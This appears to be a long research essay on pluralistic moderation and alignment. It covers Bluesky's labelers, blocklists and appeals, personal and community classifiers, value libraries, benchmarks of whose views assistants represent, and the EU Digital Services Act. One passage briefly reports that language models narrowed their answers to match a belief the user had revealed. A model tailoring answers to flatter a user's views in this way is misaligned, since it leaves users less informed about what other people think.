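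A count of subscribers on one day can't show how many people would leave a curator who behaved badly. Researchers could find out by picking cases where the curator of a popular list added someone by mistake, then tracking the list's subscriptions over the following weeks. The right to leave gives these curators a strong reason to be careful if many subscribers use it once a mistake becomes public, but little reason if hardly anyone does.

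Leaving Bluesky's own services is a bigger step. In 2024 the company's servers still held 98.9% of users' data, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. But Techdirt reports that Blacksky now has its own version of the service, which lets thousands of people use the network without Bluesky's hardware or software. Few users could build anything like that themselves, so most who want to leave will have to find another organisation they trust more than Bluesky.

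## Whose values each approach covers

Any single decision about the joke on religious dress disappoints at least 45 of every 100 people, even if the service makes it carefully. Personal classifiers could in principle give all 100 what they want, but they will sometimes misjudge their users. Which approach serves more people depends partly on whether users disagree with each other more often than the classifiers misjudge them.

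### Disagreement against error

Let *m* be the share of users who disagree with the majority's verdict on a post, and *e* the share whose personal classifier gets their verdict wrong. A uniform decision that follows the majority fails *m* of users, and personal classifiers fail *e*. If *m* is 45% and *e* is 20%, the uniform decision serves 55% of users and the classifiers serve 80%. The uniform decision does better on obvious spam. If only 5% of users want to see it, the uniform decision serves 95% and the classifiers still serve 80%.

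This comparison assumes that everyone uses a personal classifier, that hiding a post wrongly is as bad as showing one wrongly, and that what one person sees harms nobody else. It also assumes that the central model always matches the majority view. If the model instead matches the minority view with probability *c*, it fails *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*c* of users on average. When *c* is 10%, failures on the joke rise only from 45 to 46 in 100, because the two sides are nearly the same size, while failures on the spam rise from 5 to 14 in 100.

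Low uptake changes the result far more. If only 2.52% of users had personal classifiers, the same share as Bluesky accounts that subscribe to a blocklist, and everyone else got the majority's verdict, failures on the joke would fall from 45% to 44.4%.

Assuming the same *e* for every post is also unrealistic. A classifier that starts from the majority's verdict, and departs from it only when the user's past choices give a reason, should rarely let spam through. A service could instead use personal classifiers only where its users disagree. Suppose 90 posts in every 100 split users 99 to 1, the other ten split them 55 to 45, and personal classifiers are wrong 20% of the time on both kinds. Uniform decisions would give people the wrong result 5.4% of the time, and using personal classifiers for only the ten divisive posts would reduce that to 2.9%. The service would have to know which posts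 divide its users, and a dataset with one yes-or-no label per post doesn't record that.

Few studies measure *e* directly. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) simulated filters for 100 people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. It scored the filters on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to hateful and acceptable comments and has a maximum of 100. One universal filter scored 61.8, a language model given each person's sensitivities scored 74.5, and a system of several cooperating AI agents scored 81.5. The best system misjudged 313 of 1,702 cases, so *e* was about 18%. In 311 of those mistakes, it hid a comment that the person had found acceptable.

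The comparison probably overstates the advantage of personal filters. The researchers chose people spread evenly from very strict to very lenient, so these 100 disagree more than ordinary users would. The main test's 1,702 cases average 17 per person, and each person had rated between 10 and 25 comments, which suggests that the test reused ratings that had shaped the profiles. However, the personal filters were still ahead in a separate test that held some ratings back, after only two ratings from each person.

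### A library of 78 values

Those filters infer what people want from their past ratings. Alexandria, a browser extension for X, asks people to choose values from a list instead. To make the list, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 145 values from six published sources. Three were general frameworks, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and the other three were about recommender systems, Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo.

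The researchers dropped values that a single post cannot express, such as control over one's recommender, and values whose presence depends heavily on who is judging, which left 111. They then had a language model label posts from 100 people's feeds and merged any two values whose labels correlated at 0.6 or higher. The final library has 78 values.

Merging values reduces the double counting that can distort a weighted feed. But two values can appear in the same posts and still mean different things to the people who hold them. The procedure keeps whichever value comes first in the list, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that it may merge some values people would rather keep separate.

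Users raise or lower each value with a slider. A language model rates every post 0, 1 or 2 on each value the user has chosen, and the extension sorts about 70 posts at a time by the weighted sum of their ratings. X has already selected those posts, so raising "Wisdom" can move wiser posts up within that selection but can't add others to it.

To check the ratings, the researchers took 12 of the values and had five people label about 30 posts for each. The model agreed with the average of the five labels on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for "Restraint" to 100% for "Biological and Physiological Needs". On most values, the model was closer to the average than a typical human rater was.

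Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. For "Spam, Reposts, Bots", the published figures imply that people found the quality in 22 of 31 posts. A classifier that always answered "present" would have scored 71%, and Alexandria's classifier scored 74%.

The remaining 18.8% also isn't *e*, because it measures disagreement with the average judgment of five strangers, and a user may not share their idea of restraint. As with MySky's sliders, she can change how much restraint counts but not how it is defined. A classifier that matches the average perfectly could still be wrong quite often for someone with unusual views.

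The researchers interviewed 12 users, who started with the values from one source and then got the full library of 78. Ten preferred the full library, and some said its wider choice of wordings helped them find a value that made sense to them. Everyone saw the full library second, so practice with the tool may explain part of the preference.

A larger experiment gave 257 people ten minutes to adjust their own feeds. It assigned 44 of them to the full library and the rest to a single source. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people who had only its original source, and 0.07 among those with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues think people with the full library found more exact alternatives, such as "Tolerance".

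Thirty-two percent of the group used even the least popular value in the full library. The researchers conclude that people need a large library. But the average participant set about 38 values, nearly half the library, in ten minutes while also re-ranking the feed six or seven times. Some of those settings were probably quick guesses, and a ten-minute session can't show which ones people would have kept for a month.

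When asked what was missing, 84 participants with a single source named a value they couldn't find, and the full library had a counterpart for 55 of those values. This count is cautious in that it includes only matches that two researchers both found, but some of the matches were loose. For example, the suggested matches for a person who wanted art and literature were "A World of Beauty" and "Imaginative".

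The gaps included wealth, "queerness", "ally-ship" and "cultural values". The library has "Equality" and "Tolerance", but someone who wants to see more of queer life wants something different from posts in favour of tolerance.

### What assistants leave out of their answers

Researchers have to ask people whether an assistant's answers represent them, because an assistant has no list of values for users to inspect. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight assistants. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well each assistant's answer represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

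For example, a question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who held one mixed position would cover a third of the viewpoints but about two-thirds of the people.

The average assistant covered 39% of viewpoints, while 69% were covered by at least one of the eight. This is fairly direct evidence that several models can represent more people than one. Part of the gain may be luck, because a small group's average rating is noisy and eight assistants give it eight chances to reach 4. A user would also have to know which assistant to ask, and nearly a third of viewpoints were not covered by any of them.

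The answers differ less on some broad values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four model-generated answers to each of a series of everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to reflect different values. The study used two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. The researchers then placed 21 language models on the same scales.

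In English, all 21 models gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people had scores within the range the models covered. The other 59% gave answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model usually gave.

The usual way of training assistants on human preferences does little to correct this. A developer takes a request such as "I'm struggling with a loss", has a model write a few answers, and asks people which they prefer. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith. If every answer is secular, they can only pick the one they dislike least, and the data will contain no sign of what they wanted. Hiring more varied raters doesn't solve this, because they all choose from the same answers.

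Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four candidate answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one focused on security 30% of the time. When they asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Training on these more varied sets also made it much easier to move a model towards any of the values. One model prompted this way worked better than candidates drawn from 21 different models.

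The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

This weakens one argument for having many models. The 21 models could write religious answers well but rarely did so unless asked. A central developer can therefore widen what its model offers without building a separate one for each community. The developer decides separately what the model says by default, and most users will get that default.

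Broader claims that all models think alike need more caution. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known study in which many models wrote metaphors about time. In the paper's own version of the study, about 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest were varied, and different prompts produced more variety. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. The five-country survey is stronger on this point because it measured people and models on the same scales.

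A model can also narrow its answer to suit the person asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed a belief. The user may feel better represented by such an answer but learn less about what other people think.

### Whose ratings train the model

Even with better candidates, a developer must still decide whose ratings to use and how to combine them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related subjects from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, as did Black participants compared with White participants.

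The researchers then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. The differences were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

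The rule for handling disagreement had a larger effect. In the table below, a larger number means that training reduced toxicity more.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

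Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues take as a reason to preserve disagreement. But averaging did almost as well, even though it also turns several opinions into one number. Both methods may do better because they keep some information about how strongly the minority felt, which majority voting discards. The poor result from using only unanimous ratings is unsurprising, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left little training data.

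The experiment can't show which group was better served, because every result depends on toxicity scores from another language model. Finding out whether conservatives prefer a model trained on conservatives' ratings would require asking them.

Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group. A model built for women, or for conservatives, would still have to make judgments that members of that group dispute.

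### Models that follow a community

Community models can serve more people than a single decision, even if members of each community disagree. Suppose 58 of the 100 people judging the joke belong to a community where 80% would leave it up, and the other 42 belong to one where 80% would hide it. About 55 of the 100 want it left up, so a single decision to leave it up gives about 45 people a result they reject. If each community follows its own majority, that number falls to 20.

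That requires a model that can identify each community's majority view. If it picks the minority view a quarter of the time, the number of people it fails rises to 35. If it does so 42% of the time, community models do no better than a single decision that reliably follows the overall majority.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well 17 general models could work out a community's preferences. The benchmark has 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, models received a post and a profile of a community, and had to pick which of about four comments the community's members would prefer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

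Newer models might do better, and the task may understate how well the tested models can predict preferences. The benchmark infers preferences from votes, and people may vote for a comment because it is funny or appeared early. A contested decision about whether to hide a post would also usually have two options, not four.

The models were less accurate for small communities, whose norms a central team is also least likely to know. Giving the models actual conversations instead of a summary helped. On Bluesky, classifiers trained on individual blocklists predicted the list makers' decisions well, so past decisions may be a better guide to a community's standard than a description of it.

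Models can also recognise a community without having learned how its members judge. GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time when given a post, some replies and the pattern of votes. It did nearly as well when Lin and Wei withheld the votes, presumably because the subject and style of the posts were enough to identify the community.

### Who draws up the list

One objection to libraries is that they cover only the values of the people who build them. Alexandria's values came from academic frameworks, and everyone who tested it lived in the United States or was a US citizen. The community models in modular pluralism represented the left, the centre and the right, but no religious minority. Even with a free choice from either set, a user may find nothing that reflects their values.

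The same problem affects attempts to measure coverage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. If nobody in a study holds a certain view, leaving it out doesn't lower an assistant's score.

Defenders of libraries can reply that central models have builders too, and that 21 of these models leaned the same way. The builders of central models can consult the public. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

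Even when most people agree with each rule, the same people may be in the minority nearly every time. If a different 20% of people reject each rule, everyone accepts most of the rules, but if the same 20% reject every rule, a fifth of users accept none of them. Average agreement is 80% in both cases. Personal models can help more in the second case, provided someone has built one for that minority.

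An open library lets people add what is missing without first persuading a company. Blacksky did roughly this for harms that general rules overlooked. But adding to a library takes skill and time, and a group that lacks them may be no better represented than before. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether a committee should approve new values or anyone should be able to add them. A committee might reject "queerness" as too specific, while an open library would accept it but might also accept a value that promotes contempt for queer people.

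### On offer and applied well

A value can be on the list and still barely help the person who chose it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes a related distinction for assistants' answers between coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that an answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's viewpoints that people actually hold. If people hold six views on the car ban and an assistant lists five, of which only three match, the answer's coverage is 50% and its validity is 60%. The assistant could raise coverage by listing dozens of positions, including many that nobody holds.

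The corresponding danger for a library is having many unreliable classifiers. Suppose it has a suitable value for 65 of every 100 users, roughly the share of missing-value requests that Alexandria could meet, and gives 80% of those users, or 52 people, the right result on the joke. The other 35 get the majority's verdict. If they are as divided as everyone else, about 19 of them accept it and 16 don't. Together with the 13 who got the wrong result from a suitable value, the service fails about 29 people.

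People whose values are missing from a library may be in the minority more often than that. If all 35 of them reject the majority's verdict, the service fails 48 people, three more than it would with one decision for everyone.

The better improvement differs between the two cases. If the 35 are as divided as everyone else, perfecting the existing classifiers would leave about 16 people with a result they reject. If all 35 are in the minority, it would leave 35. Adding the missing values at the same 80% accuracy would leave 20 in both cases.

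## Who answers for a wrong decision

When a service wrongly hides someone's posts, that person may lose more than the readers who miss them. Suppose Sana, a comedian, jokes on Bluesky about the religious dress she wears herself. A moderator takes her for an outsider mocking a minority and labels her whole account "intolerant", which puts her posts behind a warning. The moderator was mistaken about who Sana is, and someone should be able to correct that, even though some people would call the jokes intolerant no matter who told them.

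How accountable a service is to Sana depends on whether she can see the label, learn the reason for it, and appeal to someone with the power to remove it, and on whether outsiders can check how often such mistakes happen. A service can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a public record of every label would let researchers count mistakes without obliging anyone to correct Sana's.

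### Bluesky's own moderation

Bluesky's official moderation service works much like a central platform's, because the company's app applies it to everyone. Unlike most platforms, Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as a public stream. In September 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* used that stream to audit the service's 2025 labels. The researchers retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million labels and measured how long each label took to appear. They assumed that software applied the labels that appeared within seconds and that people were involved in those that took hours or days.

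Bluesky's 2025 transparency report largely confirms this. Bluesky (2026) reports both the share of all labels that software applied (95%) and the share that moderators applied by hand.

| Label | Posts in the audit | Median time to label | Applied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn ("adult" in Bluesky's report) | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 1% |
| Nudity | 271,246 | 8.1 seconds | 18% |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 10.2 seconds | 8% |
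| Rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 100% |
| Threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 100% |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 100% |

Software handles most of the volume, while people make the judgments that depend most on values and context. Bluesky defines its "intolerant" label as discrimination against protected groups, but moderators seem to apply it more broadly. The posts given that label included abuse of Muslims, Christians and transgender people, as well as insults aimed at Donald Trump and his supporters.

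To label images automatically, Bluesky sends each one to an outside company, Hive, whose classifier scores it on 128 visual categories. In the version of Bluesky's rules that the researchers examined, 16 of those scores could trigger a label, and a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggered the "self-harm" label. One group of posts with that label shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as a political comment. The people who posted it could appeal to Bluesky, but the mistake probably began with Hive's score.

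The audit also weakens the argument that a central service treats similar cases the same way. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six of them, all by software. Moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported, so if two comedians post the same joke and readers report only one, the other may go unlabelled.

In a separate sample of labelled posts, the researchers agreed that 84% were harmful, but only 67% of those labelled "intolerant" and 51% of those labelled "rude". These figures don't measure how often the labels were wrong, because most of the disputed posts were replies, and the researchers read them without the conversation that Bluesky's moderators may have seen.

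### Whether people know they can appeal

Bluesky says 267,509 users appealed at least once in 2025 and that a person reviewed every appeal. It does not say how many succeeded. The low number of appeals is poor evidence that the decisions were right, because many people never heard about them, though the company takes it as a sign that "most enforcement decisions stand without challenge". In *Introducing the moderation inbox*, Rodericks (2026) admits that adult-content labels usually came with no message. Bluesky also had no way to contact people whose accounts were on independent servers.

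The public stream gives a rough idea of how often Bluesky reverses its decisions. The audit found 206,724 withdrawn labels on posts, less than 2% of the total. For "rude" and "intolerant" labels, the median withdrawal came 12 to 15 days after the post appeared, when most of the people likely to read it had probably already done so.

The inbox that Rodericks describes, which Bluesky released as a test version on October 30, 2026, should help. Sana would get a notice inside the app, wherever her account is hosted, and could appeal from the same screen. She could also see whether her account had strikes, which Bluesky adds for violations and removes over time. But to use the inbox, she has to switch on the app's test features. Bluesky also has not said how many strikes lead to a permanent ban (Rijo, 2026, *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts*).

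If a user successfully appeals a label, Bluesky removes it for everyone who relies on its service and restores the user's account standing, according to its *Updates to Our Moderation Process*. In the same post, Bluesky promises that its notices will include the guideline a user broke and the severity of the violation.

Knowing the reason for a decision helps people challenge it. 404 Media's *Bluesky Deletes AI Protest Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes* quotes the email that Bluesky sent Marisa Kabas when it removed the video from her account. Because the email cited the rule against non-consensual explicit material, Kabas could dispute how that rule should apply to a protest. She replied that the video was legitimate news because someone had broadcast it inside a government building as a protest.

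### The same mistake on a composable service

Suppose instead that Bluesky takes no action against Sana's account, but an interfaith group's labeler marks it "religious mockery". The owner of a blocklist called "Bigots" sees the label and adds her to the list.

| Test | Bluesky's own service | Outside labeler | Blocklist owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Sana see the decision? | Yes, with a notice if she has the inbox | Yes, if she looks for it | Yes, if she looks for it |
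| Can she learn the reason? | The guideline she broke | The label's general definition | The list's title and description |
| Who can correct it? | A Bluesky moderator, who reviews every appeal | The labeler's operator, who can refuse appeals | The list's owner, who need not reply |
| Can outsiders audit it? | Labels, but not the results of appeals | Labels, but not who subscribes | Entries and subscribers, but not reasons |

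Sana's first difficulty is finding out who made the mistake, because her audience may shrink without any message explaining why. Subscriptions to labelers are private, so even if she finds the label, she can't tell how many people it affects.

She then has to reach the interfaith group. In Bluesky's design, an appeal to a labeler is a kind of report, which the labeler can refuse to accept. Sana may also have to subscribe to the labeler that misjudged her before she can appeal through the app. Only the group can withdraw its label for all its subscribers, though individual subscribers who notice the mistake can ignore the label or unsubscribe.

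Even if the group apologises and withdraws the label, Sana stays on the blocklist, because its owner added her separately. Blocklist owners do make such mistakes, and nobody has to check their entries. According to Bluesky's transparency report, software checks the title and description of any reported list for abusive language. If it finds any, Bluesky hides the list from everyone except its owner, who can reword it and appeal. Sana might get "Bigots" hidden that way, but the owner could then rename it "Accounts I avoid" and keep her on it.

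One successful appeal to a central service can undo the whole error, but on a composable service Sana needs a separate correction from everyone who copied the error.

Supporters of composable services can reply that a labeler has much less to answer for, because it hides Sana only from people who subscribed to it, and nobody has a right to those people's attention. A duty to hear every appeal might also drive away volunteers, who already struggle with the work. This defence is good for a labeler with 50 subscribers but weaker for a blocklist with hundreds of thousands, whose owner can shut a person out of much of the network's conversation without speaking to her.

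Open records are still an advantage. Most platforms keep blocking data private, as Sokoto and colleagues point out, so outsiders could not have counted mistaken or abandoned lists on them. The audit of Bluesky's own service also depended on public labels. But a researcher who finds Sana's name on the wrong list can only publish the fact, and the list's owner can ignore it.

Better tools could make it easier for volunteers to explain their decisions. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026) describes an update to the free software that Bluesky offers to labelers. The updated software logs each report from arrival to final decision, so a group that used it could tell Sana who had labelled her and after what complaint. An app could also recommend only labelers that promise to give reasons and answer appeals.

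### Labelers that users cannot switch off

Governments have a clearer idea of whom to hold responsible. Bluesky runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil that hide posts and accounts that break national law but not the company's own rules. The official app checks where users are connecting from and applies the local labeler, with no setting to turn it off.

Hof (2025), in *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*, explains how Bluesky came to use country-based moderation in Turkey. Turkish police arrested Istanbul's mayor, an opposition leader, in March 2025, and large protests followed. Citing national security and public order, the authorities ordered 44 Bluesky accounts blocked. Between April 14 and 17, Bluesky hid 18 accounts and two posts from users in Turkey. Hof concludes that the company considers whether such an order is legally valid, not whether it is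 right.

The audit counted only 31 labels from the Turkish labeler, 68 from the German one and 16 from the Brazilian one, and none from the Indian or Russian ones. The labels often arrived days or weeks after the post, and in a few German cases nearly a year later, which suggests that Bluesky was responding to orders rather than looking for illegal posts itself.

People in Turkey can often see the hidden accounts in another app, since most other apps don't apply the country labelers. The labels are also public, so anyone can look up what a government wanted hidden. Hof expects that most people will never do this, because they use the official app.

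The Turkish authorities sent their orders to Bluesky, whose app they could block nationwide, and not to a volunteer labeler. Bluesky received 196 legal requests to take down content in 2025 and judged 132 of them valid. However, its *Community Guidelines* (2025) says the company is not responsible for what other apps on the protocol do.

Keller warned about this kind of pressure. An author whose content is hidden in Turkey can see Bluesky's label, but her real dispute is with the court that ordered it.

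### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes parts of all four tests legal duties. A hosting service that removes, hides or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the author its reasons and say whether it used automation. This applies only if the service has the author's electronic contact details. Before the inbox, Bluesky lacked those details for accounts on independent servers.

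Online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users who are still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year.

Many content moderation decisions change on appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

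These percentages show that an appeal to someone with power over the decision is worth having, because platforms reversed a meaningful share of the decisions people appealed. They don't show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal decisions that look mistaken.

But an appeal usually tests whether a company followed its own standard. The Commission says platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. A second moderator may learn that Sana wears the dress she jokes about and still decide that the jokes break the rule. Sana would then get a fair hearing under a rule that she and perhaps half of her audience reject.

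The reasons platforms give can also contain very little detail. The EU collects them in a public database, and the most common is an "other" violation of the platform's terms, according to the audit of Bluesky. In this respect, a central platform under legal supervision may reveal less about individual decisions than Bluesky's public stream does.

The Commission can fine platforms that breach the Digital Services Act up to 6% of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. It found, among other things, that X's unreliable archive of advertisements kept researchers from examining possible threats, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026).

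Small services have fewer duties under the Act. According to an outline by EMR (2022), a German institute for media law, all hosting services have a duty to give reasons. The rules on complaints and outside bodies largely exempt businesses with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. A small company that hosts a forum must therefore explain why it removed a post, but it doesn't have to run a formal appeals system.

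A volunteer labeler may not even have to explain its decisions. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* reproduces a definition of an online platform as a service that stores and disseminates information at its users' request. A labeler mainly publishes its own opinions about posts that other services store, and a blocklist owner is just a user of Bluesky. The app that hides Sana's posts probably does not have to give her reasons either, because it is following a reader's choice and not enforcing its own terms. On this reading, the Act would do little for someone whom a popular blocklist has wrongly shut out.

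Decentralised services can still choose to do more. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* says people can appeal any moderation decision on servers the Mastodon organisation moderates. It also gives an address for notices under the Act. Independent Mastodon servers make their own arrangements.

### When an assistant follows instructions

Several parties may have shaped an assistant's answer. Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on an AI company's model, and the clinic has told it not to discuss abortion. A patient who asks about abortion gets a refusal but can't see the instruction behind it, so she can't tell whether the clinic or the AI company made the decision.

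One reasonable approach is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The clinic wrote the instruction and could change it the same day, so it should answer for the refusal. If the model refused because of its training, the AI company would answer, since the clinic could only complain or switch suppliers. A published specification helps outsiders tell the two cases apart, but the patient would still need to know what instructions the clinic had added.

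The same approach works when users give the instructions. Someone who asks for the strongest case against abortion can hardly blame the company for a one-sided answer. But if a user asks for 500 insults and sends them to a shopkeeper, she has agreed to nothing and may never learn which model wrote them. The user is responsible for sending them, and the company may share the blame if it could have refused such a request and chose not to.

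Control is harder to assign when a community runs a model itself. A forum that uses gpt-oss-safeguard writes the policy and decides what to do with each label, so its members should take their complaints to the forum. If the model keeps misreading affectionate jokes like Sana's, the forum can rewrite its policy or stop using the model, but OpenAI cannot fix copies that people already run.

Courts can also block an assistant's output without having to decide whether the developer or the users who prompted it were responsible. In July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some content shared by Grok, xAI's chatbot, for insulting Turkey's founder, its president and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

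## Accuracy and the spread of errors

Appeals matter less when classifiers make few mistakes. People who build their own filters usually have little time and few labelled examples, while a company has thousands of examples and a team of testers. The gap in accuracy has narrowed because both can now start from the same large language models. But many filters built on the same model can make the same mistake.

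### Filters that people build in 15 minutes

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers a personal standard to test against. On average, people removed 35 comments. Their standards varied a great deal, and on half of the comments, at most 75% of people chose the same label.

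Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One learned from comments they labelled, and another removed comments that matched their keyword rules. For the third, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 applied the description.

The tools did not differ significantly in accuracy, the share of all comments that a filter sorted correctly. However, the GPT-4 filters had higher recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter caught, by 23 percentage points over keyword rules and 21 points over labelling. They also had the best F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove). On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes.

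Wang and colleagues prefer F1 to accuracy because most people kept more comments than they removed, but the accuracy result is also informative. If 35 of 100 comments are unwanted, 23 points of extra recall means catching about eight more of them. For accuracy to stay the same, the GPT-4 filters must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. They were therefore stricter than the keyword filters but no more accurate. A stricter filter might suit someone who receives a lot of abuse but not someone trying to build an audience.

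Participants found it hard to refine any of the filters. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing the ones they had, so precision stopped improving. One person's GPT-4 filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another participant could not teach GPT-4 the difference between a threat and an ordinary use of the word "shoot". Newer models probably follow instructions better, but they still have to infer what a user means from a few sentences.

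No tool was a clear favourite. People with vague preferences found labelling easiest, and they rated it the least frustrating. Rules suited those who wanted to avoid a particular topic, such as a bombing that had affected them personally. Prompts worked best for people who could already describe in general terms what they disliked.

### Training on a small community's posts

A community can divide the work among its members, but its moderators are often volunteers. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) tested what a Mastodon server could do with 128 labelled posts, a number they considered manageable for one administrator. They collected 219,577 posts from 50 servers and trained a separate small language model for each server.

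They then had each server fetch the partly trained models of the two servers whose trending hashtags were most like its own, and average them with its own model. No server had to share its labelled posts.

| Task | Who supplied the correct labels | Server's own model | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find harmful posts | Perspective | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Find posts by bots | Account owners | 0.69 | 0.73 |
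| Find posts that need a content warning | Authors of the posts | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The scores are macro-F1, with a maximum of 1. On a server where 5% of posts carry a content warning, a model that never added one would score about 0.49, so the local models' 0.53 is barely better. Post authors differ over what needs a warning, which probably explains why this task was the hardest.

Perspective applied one definition to every server, so the result for harmful posts doesn't show whether a local model can learn local values. But the researchers also simulated disagreement. When half of the servers objected only to the most severe posts, the other half's scores fell by less than 3%. When half of the servers reversed all their labels, shared training did worse than training alone. Sharing seems to help communities that agree on most cases and hurt those that want opposite things, though the researchers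 acknowledge that few real servers hold exactly opposite views.

Local models may also be less accurate on posts from elsewhere. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2022) studied Pleroma, another network of separate servers. A model trained on an adult-themed server scored 0.95 on that server's own posts but averaged 0.69 on posts from the others. This weakness is serious because Pleroma servers received more toxic posts from other servers than from their own users. However, these were small models from before the current generation, and a community no longer has to train its own model.

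### Current models on general harms and community rules

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three downloadable models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card, with four that companies run on their own servers. They gave each model Bluesky's definitions of "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", and tested it on about 3,300 English posts without extra training.

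The downloadable models caught 81% to 97% of the posts that broke a rule and correctly passed 91% to 100% of the others. The company-run models caught 72% to 98% and passed 93% to 99%. On rudeness, the models matched Bluesky's decisions 84% to 91% of the time. The human judges, Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers, matched each other about as often (83% to 92%).

A volunteer can therefore run a classifier about as good as a company's on these tasks. But the test was easier than real moderation in one respect, because the posts Bluesky had not labelled were a random sample and many were presumably harmless small talk. The test sets also contained far more rule-breaking posts than a normal feed. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 posts are rude. A model that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest will flag 19 rude posts and about 39 acceptable ones, so two-thirds of its flags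 will be wrong.

Community rules are harder to apply than general definitions of harm. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models that read ordinary text but return only a choice or a probability. One benchmark has 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. Each pair comes from the same discussion, and only one of the two comments broke a rule of its forum. For each comment, the model must name the broken rule or answer that there was none. The table compares Jev, the better of the two models, with GPT-5.2.

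| Model and what it received | Correct overall | Broken rules correctly named | Acceptable comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no rule broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, without the surrounding discussion | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev, all the forum's rules | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, all the rules and five similar past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

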